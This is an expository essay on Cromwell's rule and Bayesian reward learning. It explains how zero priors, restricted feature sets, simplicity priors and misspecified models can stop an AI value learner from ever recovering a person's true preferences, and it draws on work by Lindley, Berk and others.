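# Cromwell's rule and the value hypotheses an AI system rules out in advance

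## Cromwell's rule and how a machine learns what people value

Cromwell's rule is a principle of Bayesian statistics, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as evidence arrives. Under the rule, nobody should give a claim about the world a probability of exactly zero or one unless logic alone settles the claim. The British statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule and gave its best-known illustration. If someone gives zero probability to the moon being made of green cheese, Bayesian updating keeps that probability at zero even after astronauts return with samples of the cheese. In a passage from his textbook *Making Decisions* (1991 edition, page 104) that Statistics How To reproduces, Lindley advised giving the idea a small probability, which could be as low as one in a million.

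Cromwell's rule applies to AI systems that learn what people want by Bayesian updating, as some do. Such a system starts with several candidate accounts of what its users value, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as the users react to its behaviour. If the correct candidate starts at zero, it stays there however often the users object. Hardly any engineer would enter that zero on purpose, but seemingly ordinary engineering decisions, such as which distances a robot measures, can introduce it unintentionally.

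### The name and the exact statement

In the summer of 1650 Oliver Cromwell's army lay outside Edinburgh. The Scottish church, the Kirk, supported the return of Charles II, whose father the English had executed the year before. Cromwell wanted the Kirk to withdraw that support, and on 3 August he wrote to its General Assembly from Musselburgh, in a letter that the historian Thomas Carlyle prints in full in *Oliver Cromwell's Letters and Speeches*. He asked whether everything the ministers said infallibly agreed with the Word of God, then wrote, "in the bowels of Christ, think it possible you may be mistaken." He also complained that the ministers were hiding the English army's papers from their own people, while Scottish papers circulated freely among his soldiers. The appeal failed, and the two armies fought at Dunbar a month later.

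The complaint about the papers differs from Lindley's problem because the evidence might still persuade someone who hasn't seen it, whereas no amount of evidence will persuade someone who gave the hypothesis a prior probability of zero.

In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, Lindley (1980) proposed an extra requirement for Bayesian reasoning that he said "might be called Cromwell's rule". The rule also appears on page 91 of his book *Understanding Uncertainty*, according to Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, a web page from the Statistical Laboratory at Cambridge.

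In the 1980 statement, Lindley asked that no value get probability zero when a quantity can take only finitely many values. When the quantity varies continuously, he asked that the probability density never be zero or, in an alternative wording, that no open set have probability zero. He needed a different requirement here because a smooth distribution over lengths, for example, gives probability zero to any single exact length. An open set on a line is, roughly, any stretch with some width. So a desk may have probability zero of being exactly 1.5 metres long, but there must be some probability that its length falls within a millimetre of that, or within a thousandth of a millimetre.

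Lindley made an exception for logic. A long and accurate calculation can establish the millionth digit of π, and people then need not assign any probability to the other nine digits. Some would extend the rule to logical facts, and philosophers dispute whether anyone can follow it when there are infinitely many possibilities.

### Why a zero stays a zero

Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, explained probabilities by comparing them with draws from an urn. Giving a claim a probability of one in a million means being as unsure of it as of drawing the only red ball from an urn of a million balls. A probability of zero corresponds to an urn with no red balls. He also related probabilities to betting odds. Odds of *o* to 1 against a claim correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + *o*), which is above zero unless the odds are infinite.

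Odds are also the easiest form in which to watch beliefs change. Write H for a hypothesis and D for some data. The probability of H before the data is its prior, and the probability of H afterwards is its posterior. The likelihood is the probability of the data if H is true. Bayes' theorem connects them:

P(H given D) = P(D given H) × P(H) / P(D)

The same equation holds with "not H" in place of H. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(D) and leaves the odds form:

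posterior odds of H = prior odds of H × [P(D given H) / P(D given not H)]

The ratio in brackets, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the data favour H. If the cheese hypothesis starts with a probability of one in a million, and each sample the astronauts produce is ten times more likely if the moon is cheese than if it is rock, one sample raises the odds from about 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000. Six samples raise the odds by a factor of a million, which makes them about even. A seventh raises them to about 10 to 1 in favour of cheese, a probability of about 91 percent. This calculation requires the samples to be independent, because six slices from the same suspicious bag count as little more than one.

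A probability that starts at zero stays there, because zero times ten, or times a million, is still zero. On a logarithmic scale, each sample moves the odds one step to the right, and the believer who starts at one in a million is six steps from the middle. A probability of exactly zero is infinitely far to the left, as Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out, so no finite number of samples can bring it to the middle.

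If the data are impossible under every hypothesis with nonzero probability, then P(D) is zero and the theorem gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Even then, the excluded hypothesis gains no probability.

Evidence can in principle rescue a hypothesis with a very small prior, but no amount of feedback can rescue one with a prior of exactly zero. A hypothesis that starts at one in 10<sup>30</sup> needs thirty independent samples, each favoring it ten to one, to reach even odds. A user who corrects a household machine twice a week and then gives up may never supply enough. For that user, a positive prior too small for the available feedback to raise far can have much the same effect as a prior of zero.

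### How a model writes zeros by itself

Lindley's 1980 paper also contains an example in which, unlike in the cases so far, nobody declares a zero probability, and this example is the better guide to what happens in machines.

In an example from Lindley, a scientist models a long sequence of ones and zeros as tosses of a fair coin, so each symbol has probability one half of being a one, whatever came before. After a hundred zeros in a row, she still gives probability one half to the next symbol being a one. Her beliefs are consistent with the laws of probability, but a second scientist calls them unscientific. Her model gave no probability to any bias other than one half, so the hundred zeros could not count as evidence that the coin was biased.

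The obvious fix is to let the coin have an unknown bias and spread some probability density over every possible value. A run of zeros then leads the model to expect more zeros. But if the symbols alternate, 0, 1, 0, 1, the model still gives the next symbol a probability of about one half, because half the symbols are ones, even though the pattern is obvious. Letting each symbol depend on the one before it solves this, but not the repeating pattern 011011. There, a zero is always followed by a one, but a one is followed equally often by a one or a zero, so a model that looks back only one symbol can't predict what follows a one. Looking back two symbols is enough for this pattern but not for some longer ones.

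Each of these models looks reasonable until one compares it with the next. The unknown-bias coin model gives positive density to every bias, as the rule requires, but zero density to nearly everything the next model can describe. Whether someone has obeyed Cromwell's rule therefore depends on which space of possibilities one checks.

Lindley advised using a simple model rather than the largest imaginable one, giving it a probability near one, and being ready to abandon it when the data turn strange. He also showed that treating the simple model as certainly true is safe at first. If it has only a small probability ε of being wrong, doing so shifts any prediction by less than 2ε. With ε at 1 percent, no prediction moves by as much as two percentage points. This bound holds only while the probability of error stays small. Suppose data arrive that are a thousand times likelier if the simple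 model is wrong. Someone who gave the model a 1 percent chance of being wrong now has odds of 1,000 to 99 against it, or about a 91 percent probability that it is wrong, while someone who rounded the 1 percent down to zero still trusts the model completely.

A reasoner in that position is unlikely to notice the error from the inside, and a result of the statistician Philip Dawid, which Lindley discusses, shows why. People are calibrated if about 70 percent of the things to which they give a 70 percent probability turn out true, and likewise for every other figure. Dawid proved that every Bayesian expects, with probability one, to be calibrated, but that probability is calculated from the Bayesian's own model. The believer in the fair coin is certain she is well calibrated because, under her faulty model, a long string of zeros will practically never occur.

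### Learning a reward function from behaviour

A machine acting on someone's behalf needs some representation of what that person wants. This is usually a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome or action a number for how good it is. The rule is often too hard to write by hand. Most people could not say how many seconds of delay they would accept to keep a cup of coffee five centimetres further from a laptop, though they make such trade-offs every day. So researchers have the machine infer the rule from what people do.

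In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed three principles for building beneficial AI. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) suggest that training a machine with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from 2007, can be seen as a way of putting these principles into practice. A designer sets a prior over possible reward functions, a person demonstrates a task, and Bayes' theorem turns the prior and the demonstrations into a posterior. The machine then acts in a way that should do well under that posterior.

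Each candidate reward function is a value hypothesis, a proposal about what the person wants. The hypothesis class is the set of all value hypotheses the machine can represent.

Take a household robot that carries cups from the kitchen to a desk. For every path its arm might follow, it computes three features, a feature being a measured aspect of an outcome. They are the arm's speed, the cup's distance from the table and the cup's distance from a laptop. It scores a path by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up:

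reward = w₁ × speed + w₂ × distance from table + w₃ × distance from laptop

A positive w₃ means the person likes cups kept away from the laptop. A negative w₂ means they like cups carried low, where a dropped cup would not fall as far. A value hypothesis sets the three weights to particular numbers, so learning what the person values means learning the weights. The robot does not compute the cup's distance from the person's body.

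People can teach the robot by guiding its arm along a path they like (a demonstration), pushing the arm while it moves (a correction), or watching two paths and naming the better one (a comparison). Each can be read as a choice. A demonstration picks one path out of all those available, a correction picks the new path over the one the robot had planned, and a comparison picks one of two.

To learn from a choice, the robot needs a likelihood: how probable was this choice if the person's weights were such and such? Assuming that people always choose the best option would be a mistake, and Cromwell's rule shows how bad a mistake. Under that assumption any slip of the hand has probability zero given the person's true weights. A single slip would therefore send the true hypothesis to zero for good. The standard assumption is softer. People choose better options more often, but not always, and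 the chance of a choice depends on how much better it is:

P(person picks option a) = exp(β × reward of a) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

This noisy-choice model is called Boltzmann rationality. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If the rewards of two options differ by 1, the person picks the better one 50 percent of the time when β is 0, 73 percent when it is 1, 88 percent when it is 2, and more than 99 percent when it is 5. These probabilities depend only on differences in reward. Because the exponential of a finite number is never zero, every option has some chance of being chosen, so no single choice can eliminate a hypothesis.

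Bajgar and colleagues use the same formula for demonstrations with many steps, but they replace the immediate reward with the total reward the person can expect from taking an action and then acting as well as possible. Later rewards count somewhat less than earlier ones.

### The robot learns about the laptop, and not about the body

Suppose the robot offers two paths to the desk with the same speed and the same height above the table. One passes 10 centimetres from the laptop, and the other, a detour, passes 60 centimetres from it. Consider two value hypotheses that differ only in w₃. Under "laptop matters", w₃ is 2 per metre, so the detour is better by 2 × 0.5 = 1. Under "laptop is irrelevant", w₃ is zero and the paths are equally good. With β at 2, a person who cares about the laptop takes the detour 88 percent of the time, and a person who does not care takes it 50 percent. Each detour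 the robot observes therefore multiplies the odds of "laptop matters" by 0.88/0.50, or about 1.76.

If that hypothesis starts with a probability of one in ten, four detours bring it just past even odds. If it starts at one in a million, it needs twenty-five, many more than the six cheese samples. Each choice is weak evidence because someone indifferent to the laptop would take the detour half the time anyway, so a single choice between two paths can favour a rival hypothesis over indifference by at most a factor of two. Enough detours will still persuade the robot, even from the lower starting probability.

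Now the person is sitting at the desk, and two paths again have the same speed, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. One path carries the hot coffee 10 centimetres from the person's chest, and the other carries it 60 centimetres away. Each time the robot starts on the near path, the person pushes its arm across to the far one.

The robot computes the same three features for both paths. Whatever the weights, then, both paths get the same reward, and every value hypothesis in the class gives the push a probability of exactly one half. The likelihood ratio between any two hypotheses is 1. A hundred pushes multiply the odds by 1 a hundred times, and the posterior at the end is the prior the robot started with. (A real push would usually disturb one of the measured distances too, and then the robot does learn something, though not necessarily something true.)

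If the designer gives each of the three weights a Gaussian prior, the density is positive at every real value, so Lindley's condition holds within the robot's hypothesis class. But in a larger class with a fourth weight, w₄, for distance from the body, the robot's class is only the slice where w₄ is exactly zero. The prior therefore gives zero probability to any region that excludes w₄ = 0, and the person's true values lie in such a region. The robot's class is related to the four-weight class as the unknown-bias coin is to the model that looks back one symbol.

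The general formulation has the same property. Bajgar and colleagues define a reward function as taking in the action and the features of a situation, not the situation itself. If two situations have identical features, every reward function in the class gives them the same reward for a given action. Every learner of this type needs some set of features, and the set can be very rich. In their video game experiments, the method learned from raw pixels, which retain far more information than three distances do. But the prior still gives zero probability to any reward function that depends on information the features leave out.

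This problem differs from a better-known one, which is that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues give that as a reason to prefer a full posterior over a single best guess. A posterior helps there because the true reward function keeps some probability even when the data cannot separate it from its rivals, and a cautious machine can allow for it. The cup robot's posterior gives no probability to the possibility that the person's body matters. The robot may be very uncertain about all three weights, as Russell's second principle requires, but that uncertainty will never make it more careful around the person's chest.

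The robot's designer did not explicitly give any hypothesis a prior probability of zero, but the choice of three features did so implicitly. Anyone building such a learner must also choose the form of the reward function, the range the prior covers, how to approximate the posterior, and how reliable to assume people are. Which of those choices also assign zero probability to a hypothesis unintentionally?

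## Deciding what it takes to leave a value hypothesis open

Checking those choices requires a way to tell harmful zero probabilities from harmless ones, because even a broad prior assigns many of them. The cup robot's Gaussian prior gives probability zero to every exact value of w₃, including 2 per metre, yet the robot can still learn that w₃ is close to 2. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether such zeros are a fault. Regularity is their name for the strict requirement that a rational agent give probability zero only to what it is certain is false.

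### The case for regularity

Abner Shimony and John Kemeny both used betting to argue for the demand in 1955. Suppose someone gives a claim probability zero. She then values a bet that pays £1 if the claim is true at £0, so she should be willing to sell it for nothing. If she does, she pays out £1 if the claim is true and gains nothing if it is false. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) presents this as an "almost-Dutch Book". A full Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money in every case, whereas this bet loses in only some.

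In 1980 Brian Skyrms and David Lewis added two arguments from learning. The first is the problem behind Cromwell's rule. Lewis wrote that a person with such zeros "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". The second is that someone might learn that a claim she gave probability zero is true. Bayes' theorem divides by the probability she gave that claim, which is zero, so it would leave her with no beliefs at all.

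In *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, Easwaran (2014) sets out these three arguments and adds a fourth, which he suspects persuades most defenders though few write it down. Someone who considers a thing possible is surely more confident in it than in a contradiction. So if zero is the lowest possible degree of belief, she misreports her state of mind by giving that thing zero.

### Why nearly every exact value gets zero

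The main objection is that no prior can give positive probability to every exact value of a weight. Suppose a weight w can take any value between 0 and 1. At most ten values can have a probability of one tenth or more, since eleven would push the total past 1. At most a hundred can have a probability of one hundredth or more, and so on. Every value with positive probability is on one of these finite lists, so going through the lists in order would eventually count them all. The numbers between 0 and 1 are uncountable, so any prior gives nearly all of them zero probability. The same holds for vectors of any number of weights.

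Skyrms and Lewis knew this and proposed allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are larger than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Abraham Robinson had constructed a number system containing infinitesimals, the hyperreals, in the 1960s. An exact weight could then have an infinitesimal probability instead of zero, which would preserve regularity. Easwaran reports that philosophers working in the area generally accepted this answer for decades.

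Timothy Williamson used an endless run of coin tosses to argue that infinitesimal probabilities can't keep every possibility above zero. Let p be the probability that a fair coin lands heads on every toss, forever. The first toss must land heads, which has probability one half, and so must every toss from the second onwards. Those later tosses are themselves an endless run of fair tosses, so they all land heads with probability p. Hence p = p/2, and only zero equals half of itself, even among the hyperreals. A defender can insist that the run with one more toss has half the probability, but then the probability depends on where one starts counting. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* extends the objection to space, where regular probabilities change when one moves a set of outcomes without changing its shape.

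Infinitesimals have a simpler problem for a machine that learns. Easwaran shows that if a claim starts with an infinitesimal probability, only evidence that was itself infinitesimally probable can raise it to an ordinary one. The probability of A after learning B is at most P(A)/P(B), and an infinitesimal divided by an ordinary positive number is still infinitesimal. The cup robot learns from detours and pushes, and its model gives these ordinary probabilities, such as 0.5 and 0.88. An infinitesimal prior on an exact weight would stay infinitesimal after any finite amount of that feedback, so the robot would be no more able to learn that weight than if the designer had set its prior to zero.

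The other reply leaves the probability values as they are and treats conditional probability as basic. Karl Popper proposed this in 1955, allowing the probability of A given B to exist even when B has probability zero. Hájek defends that kind of view in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*. He proves that every probability assignment gives uncountably many genuine possibilities zero, an infinitesimal, a vague value or no value, and he concludes that the ratio formula cannot be an adequate analysis of conditional probability. In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* (2012), he goes further and argues that regularity conflicts with the Bayesian account of rational action.

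Easwaran uses the same tools against the four arguments. Conditional probabilities that exist in their own right let an agent update on something she had given probability zero. The bet's expected gain at a price of £0 is exactly zero, and the agent may break the tie by noticing that she can only lose. She can also rank a possible event above an impossible one when both have probability zero, for instance because only the impossible event corresponds to the empty set of possibilities. This ranking is still in dispute. *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity* (Thong, 2023) gives a counterexample to the ways Bruno de Finetti, Hájek and Easwaran order such events.

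His answer on stubbornness matters most for value learning. He argues that if people can observe events of probability zero, learning that one has occurred can raise another claim's probability above zero, and that if they cannot, it is not a fault to stay unconvinced by everything they can observe.

That is a good defence of the zero on w₃ = 2. No finite number of detours could distinguish a weight of 2 from a weight of 2.0000001, so a robot that never becomes confident of the exact figure has missed nothing. But the argument doesn't defend the zero on "distance from the body matters". If the person pushed the arm away a hundred times, a robot with the fourth weight would have strong evidence that distance matters. The actual robot's model gives those pushes an ordinary positive probability, so the special rules for updating on evidence of probability zero don't apply. Lewis therefore had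 reason to complain about the zero on a whole region, though the zero on a single point is harmless here.

### A demand that a designer can meet

Lindley's wording for continuous quantities suggests a workable requirement, which is that every neighbourhood of a reward function should have positive probability, even if the function itself has none. A neighbourhood of a weight of 0.3 is any interval around it, such as 0.29 to 0.31. The support of the prior is the set of reward functions whose every neighbourhood has positive probability.

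A designer can spread probability smoothly, as a density, or put some of it on one exact value, as a point mass. Here are four priors on a single weight between 0 and 1.

| Prior on w | Exactly 0.3 | Within 0.01 of 0.3 | Within 0.01 of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even density from 0 to 1 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| Even density from 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal point masses at 0, 0.1, 0.2, … 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0 |
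| Half on exactly 0, half spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1% | 1% |

The first and last priors leave every weight open. The second rules out every weight below 0.5. The third rules out a weight of 0.35, even though it looks best by the strict standard of regularity because it alone gives exactly 0.3 a nonzero probability.

Suppose the true weight is 0.3 and the robot repeatedly offers a detour with a benefit of w and a penalty of 0.3. The person is indifferent, so they take the detour about half the time. The first prior gives the interval from 0.29 to 0.31 a probability of 2 percent. With β at 10, about 400 such choices raise that probability to roughly 68 percent, and 1,600 raise it to roughly 95 percent. The probability of exactly 0.3 is zero throughout, but the robot can still learn that the weight is close to 0.3. Under the second prior, the interval's probability stays at zero however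 many choices the robot sees.

The fourth prior is useful when it is plausible that someone is completely indifferent to the laptop and that indifference would change the design. Under a pure density, the robot can conclude that the weight is very small but never that it is exactly zero, so the prior should include a point mass at zero.

Leaving neighbourhoods of reward functions open is enough, because a slightly wrong reward function does little harm. Suppose the robot's reward function differs from the person's by at most δ on every outcome. When the robot picks the action its own function scores highest, it may overrate that action by up to δ and underrate the person's favourite by up to δ, so the person loses at most 2δ. This bound holds only if the two functions are close on every outcome. They could agree on every path the robot tried in the laboratory and disagree badly about paths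 near a stove. A designer who measures closeness only on the laboratory paths will wrongly count them as neighbours.

### Mistakes in logic

Lindley exempted logical falsehoods from the rule, but it is easy to misapply that exemption in value learning. Suppose a person prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. No reward function can assign the three drinks numbers that match these preferences, and an engineer may treat this as certain. But logic does not settle whether an actual person has circular preferences, so an engineer who gives that possibility probability zero because "that isn't a reward function" has broken the rule.

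A reasoner can also get the logic wrong. Suppose a checking program reports that two candidate reward functions score every path identically, so an engineer deletes one as a duplicate. If she had instead allowed a one-in-ten-thousand chance that the program was mistaken and the deleted function was the right one, ten choices that each favoured that function five to one would have raised its odds to nearly a thousand to one.

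Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of one, which seems to rule out this doubt, but there are two ways to allow it. The first is to apply Cromwell's rule to the claim that a certain program ran correctly on a certain computer, which is an ordinary claim about the world. The second is to follow Easwaran, who defines the possibilities as whatever the agent has not ruled out, even if some of them are contradictory. On his definition, someone unsure of the millionth digit of π has ten possibilities open, though nine are incoherent. Few engineers will want a reward learner to be uncertain about arithmetic in general. Doubt about particular programs is much less burdensome, and it covers the mistakes that engineers actually make.

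### A prior over every computable utility function

One response to the danger of excluding regions is to exclude as few as possible. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposed an agent with a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each, given everything the agent has done and observed. A utility function replaces the reward function here, but it scores a whole course of events or a state of the world. In the passage quoted in LessWrong's *Value Learning*, the agent calculates an expected value over the whole pool. For each action, it considers the histories that might follow, scores each one with every function in the pool, and weights the scores by the probabilities.

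In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) describe a chess program with two utility functions in its pool. The first is the true one and has probability 2/3. It scores a loss as −1, while the second scores it as +1. The expected utility of losing is −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so the program prefers a neutral position worth 0. The program learns from rewards, and under each function a reward has probability one if it equals that function's score and zero otherwise. If the program loses a game and a faulty sensor reports +1, the probability of the true function drops to zero permanently. A wide pool therefore gives little protection when the likelihood contains zeros. Everitt and Hutter designed their agent to have no incentive to tamper with the sensor, but they acknowledge that a misleading signal could still arise by accident.

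Their experiment used a pool of ten functions. To include every computable function, a designer could weight each hypothesis by its simplicity, as Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 for predicting sequences. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the usual weight as 2<sup>−K</sup>, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the hypothesis. Each extra bit halves the prior, and a hypothesis that takes 20 bits gets about one millionth. The weights add up to no more than 1 if no program is the beginning of another.

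Wyeth and Hutter apply these weights to hypotheses about the environment. Everitt and Hutter left open whether a designer could find simplicity-weighted priors over utility functions and over the environment that agree well enough for their method to work.

Such a prior includes the cup robot's missing fourth weight at every value a program can compute, along with every rule about stoves, guests and spilled coffee that anybody could write as a program. There are only countably many programs, so most exact weights still get zero probability. But every interval, however short, contains computable numbers and so gets positive probability. Similarly, according to Arbital, sensible universal priors seem never to give exactly zero or one to any future observation.

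An agent can give every possible observation some probability and still rule out some values in advance. The cup robot gave each push a probability of one half but had no hypothesis in which the person's body mattered. A universal prior has the same limit if the utility functions score only what the agent perceives, because then no program of any length can represent a person who cares about something the perceptions do not reveal.

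Wyeth and Hutter also exclude discontinuous utility functions. A utility function is continuous if a long enough beginning of any history determines that history's utility to any desired precision. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. In their example, the agent may press a button once, and pressing it at step t earns 1 − 1/t, so waiting one more step always earns more, but waiting forever earns nothing. However, requiring continuity also rules out the value "never break this promise" if a breach in a million years counts as heavily as a breach tomorrow, because no finite beginning of a history can establish that the promise is never broken. Yet that value is not strange, and it does have a best policy, which is to keep the promise.

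A simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit needed to write it down. A value hypothesis that needs a hundred more bits than its rival, about a dozen characters of text, so starts with odds of about 10<sup>30</sup> to one against it, which one household's feedback may never overcome. The choice of programming language also matters, because a rule that is short in one language can be long in another.

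### The price of breadth

An agent that chooses by expected utility multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the utility that hypothesis assigns, then adds the results. With infinitely many hypotheses, the sum may not converge. If hypothesis n has probability 1/2<sup>n</sup> and assigns a utility of 2<sup>n</sup>, each hypothesis adds 1 to the total, which grows without limit.

A prior that falls faster does not avoid this problem for an agent that gives some probability to every computable environment. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) proved that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities for such an agent only if it is bounded, meaning that its values stay between some floor and some ceiling.

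The proof uses a function, B, that exceeds every computable function infinitely often. In a list of all programs, B(j) is the largest number that any of the first j programs outputs on a given input before halting. For each program that sets a new record, de Blanc constructs an environment that matches everything the agent has observed so far and then delivers a utility at least as large as the record. The probability of that environment may be tiny, but he assumes a computable positive lower limit on such probabilities, so they can shrink only at a computable rate. The utility is therefore larger than one divided by the probability infinitely often. Each time, their product is at least 1, so the sum cannot converge.

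More observation does not help. These environments predict the past perfectly, so no evidence gathered so far counts against them.

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts and perceives over many steps. If a computable procedure can find perceptions that guarantee a utility above any given level, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If the same holds for utilities below any given level too, it is undefined. The agent then has no way to compare policies by expected utility. De Blanc needs three assumptions: the agent gives every computable environment positive probability, with the lower limit just described; utility depends only on what the agent perceives; and a computation can witness that utility has no limit. He considered the second perhaps the most questionable, likening it to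 supposing that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends and not about the people themselves.

The proof needs all three assumptions. If utility depends on something other than perceptions, convergence has to be checked case by case. Expected utility also converges for some uncomputable utility functions, such as de Blanc's example of a utility equal to the length of the shortest program that generates the perceptions. Another option is to exclude some computable environments, but that again assigns zero probability to some hypotheses about the world. De Blanc thought the simplest approach might be to bound the utility function, which guarantees convergence. Wyeth and Hutter don't need to assume a bound, because their agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts at each step, and a continuous utility function on such histories always has a maximum.

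The trouble is worse for an agent that is also uncertain about values. Suppose it assigns even a one-in-a-billion probability to an unbounded utility function of de Blanc's kind. That function contributes an infinite or undefined term to the agent's expected utility, and multiplying the term by a billionth doesn't make it finite. Unless other functions in the pool cancel it, the agent can no longer rank its options. So an agent that maximises expected utility cannot in general keep every computable environment and every computable utility function open at once.

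Bounding utility is the better sacrifice, but it rules out the view, which some people hold, that saving twice as many lives is always twice as good, however large the numbers. A bounded substitute could score x lives saved as x/(1 + x/1,000,000), which never reaches a million. It scores a thousand lives at about 999, so up to that scale the two views hardly differ. They disagree about whether to save a million lives for certain or take a one-in-ten chance of saving a hundred million. The gamble is ten times as good on the unbounded view, while the certain million is about five times as good on the substitute. A designer can raise the ceiling so that the views disagree only at larger numbers, and can ignore the disagreement for a machine that carries cups across a room.

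## Working out where feedback leads when the true values are excluded

A designer who has to leave out some hypotheses may leave out the true one. The learner then usually becomes almost certain of whichever remaining hypothesis best predicts the person's choices, even though none of them fits the person.

### Becoming certain of a wrong hypothesis

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between A and B, and picks A 80 percent of the time. The system has two hypotheses about the person's values. Under hypothesis one, the person would pick A 60 percent of the time, and under hypothesis two, 30 percent. The true hypothesis, which gives 80 percent, has a prior of zero.

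Each choice of A doubles the odds of hypothesis one against hypothesis two, because 0.6/0.3 = 2. Each choice of B multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, 16 choices of A and 4 of B bring the odds to 2<sup>16</sup> × (4/7)<sup>4</sup>, or about 7,000 to 1, so the system gives hypothesis one a probability of 99.99 percent. After 100 choices in the same proportion, the odds are above 10<sup>19</sup> to 1.

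Hypothesis one predicts those 100 choices poorly. If it were true, 80 or more choices of A would occur in fewer than one in 50,000 sets of 100 choices. But Bayes' theorem makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1, so hypothesis one gains whatever probability hypothesis two loses, however badly both predict the choices.

How much this matters depends on what the system does next. Hypothesis one is right that the person prefers A but understates how strongly. In the noisy-choice model with β at 1, picking A 80 percent of the time means that A is better by 1.39, while 60 percent means that it is better by only 0.41. Suppose A now comes with a delay that lowers its value to the person by 1, and the system knows this. The person still prefers A by 0.39, but the system delivers B because it puts A's original advantage at only 0.41. It also assigns almost no value to asking first, since it has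 hardly any doubt left.

### Berk's theorem

The KL divergence measures how badly a hypothesis predicts. It is the average log-likelihood that someone loses per observation by predicting with the hypothesis instead of the truth. For hypothesis one it is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.0915

in units called nats, where a gain of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. For hypothesis two it is about 0.534. Hypothesis one therefore gains about 0.443 nats per choice on its rival, or 8.85 nats over 20 choices, which is the factor of 7,000 again.

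Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a short argument for why this happens with any two hypotheses. The logarithm of the odds starts at the logarithm of the prior odds, and each observation adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. By the law of large numbers, the average addition approaches the difference between the two KL divergences. So after n observations, roughly,

odds of one against two = prior odds × exp(n × (KL of two − KL of one))

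The prior odds stay fixed while the exponent keeps growing, so if both hypotheses start above zero, the one with the smaller divergence ends up with nearly all the probability, even if neither is true.

The divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts the person's choices, not how close it is to their values. It also doesn't measure distance in percentage points. A hypothesis that predicts A 97 percent of the time is nearer to the true 80 percent than hypothesis one is, but its divergence is 0.225, more than twice as large, because it gives B a probability of only 3 percent and the person picks B a fifth of the time.

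The general result comes from Berk (1966), *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, which proved that under certain conditions the posterior eventually concentrates on a particular set of hypotheses, called the asymptotic carrier. This set contains only the true value if the model is correct, but can contain several hypotheses if it is incorrect. When it contains several, the probabilities assigned to them need not converge.

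A tie shows how that can happen. A hypothesis that predicts 93.1 percent has almost exactly the same divergence as hypothesis one. If these are the system's only two hypotheses, the odds between them have no overall drift, but each choice still shifts them, and the shifts accumulate. After 400 choices, there is about an even chance that the odds favour one hypothesis or the other by more than 100,000 to 1. The system therefore spends most of its time nearly certain of one hypothesis, but luck determines which one, and later choices can reverse it.

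Later work mostly concerns when the posterior does settle. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which it converges to a single point, again without assuming that the model is right. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theory to very flexible models, such as those that allow any smooth curve. They assume that the observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution, that the prior puts enough probability near the hypothesis with the least divergence, and that the class is not too complex for the amount of data. The condition on the prior is not sufficient by itself. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, constructed examples in which it holds but the posterior still fails to concentrate near that hypothesis.

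Some wrong assumptions are harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a learner fitting a curve to noisy data can wrongly assume bell-shaped errors and still recover the right curve, because the hypothesis with the least divergence has the right curve and the wrong noise. This doesn't help the cup robot, because every hypothesis it can represent gives distance from the body a weight of zero.

The learner's stated uncertainty is unreliable too, even as a guide to the best hypothesis in its class. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, showed that the posterior narrows to a bell curve centred near the hypothesis with the least divergence, but often with the wrong width. In their example, a model assumes that measurements have a standard deviation of 1. If the real figure is 3, the model's 95 percent interval for the mean contains the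 true mean only about 49 percent of the time, and taking more measurements doesn't improve this.

### What the reassuring theorems assume

There are also theorems that Bayesian learners find the truth, and a designer who trusts feedback to correct a bad prior may well have one in mind. Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*, prove one for inverse optimisation, a problem close to value learning that involves working backwards from someone's decisions to the objective they were pursuing. The unknown is a vector of parameters in that objective, much like the robot's weights.

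They prove that the posterior probability of any open set around the true parameters approaches 1 as decisions accumulate, given four assumptions. Different parameters must lead to different best decisions in at least some situations that come up. The noise must not hide the difference between decisions. Predictions must change smoothly near the true parameters. Finally, the prior must give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true parameters. The proof relies on Lorraine Schwartz's 1965 theorem, which requires positive prior probability on the hypotheses whose KL divergence from the truth is small.

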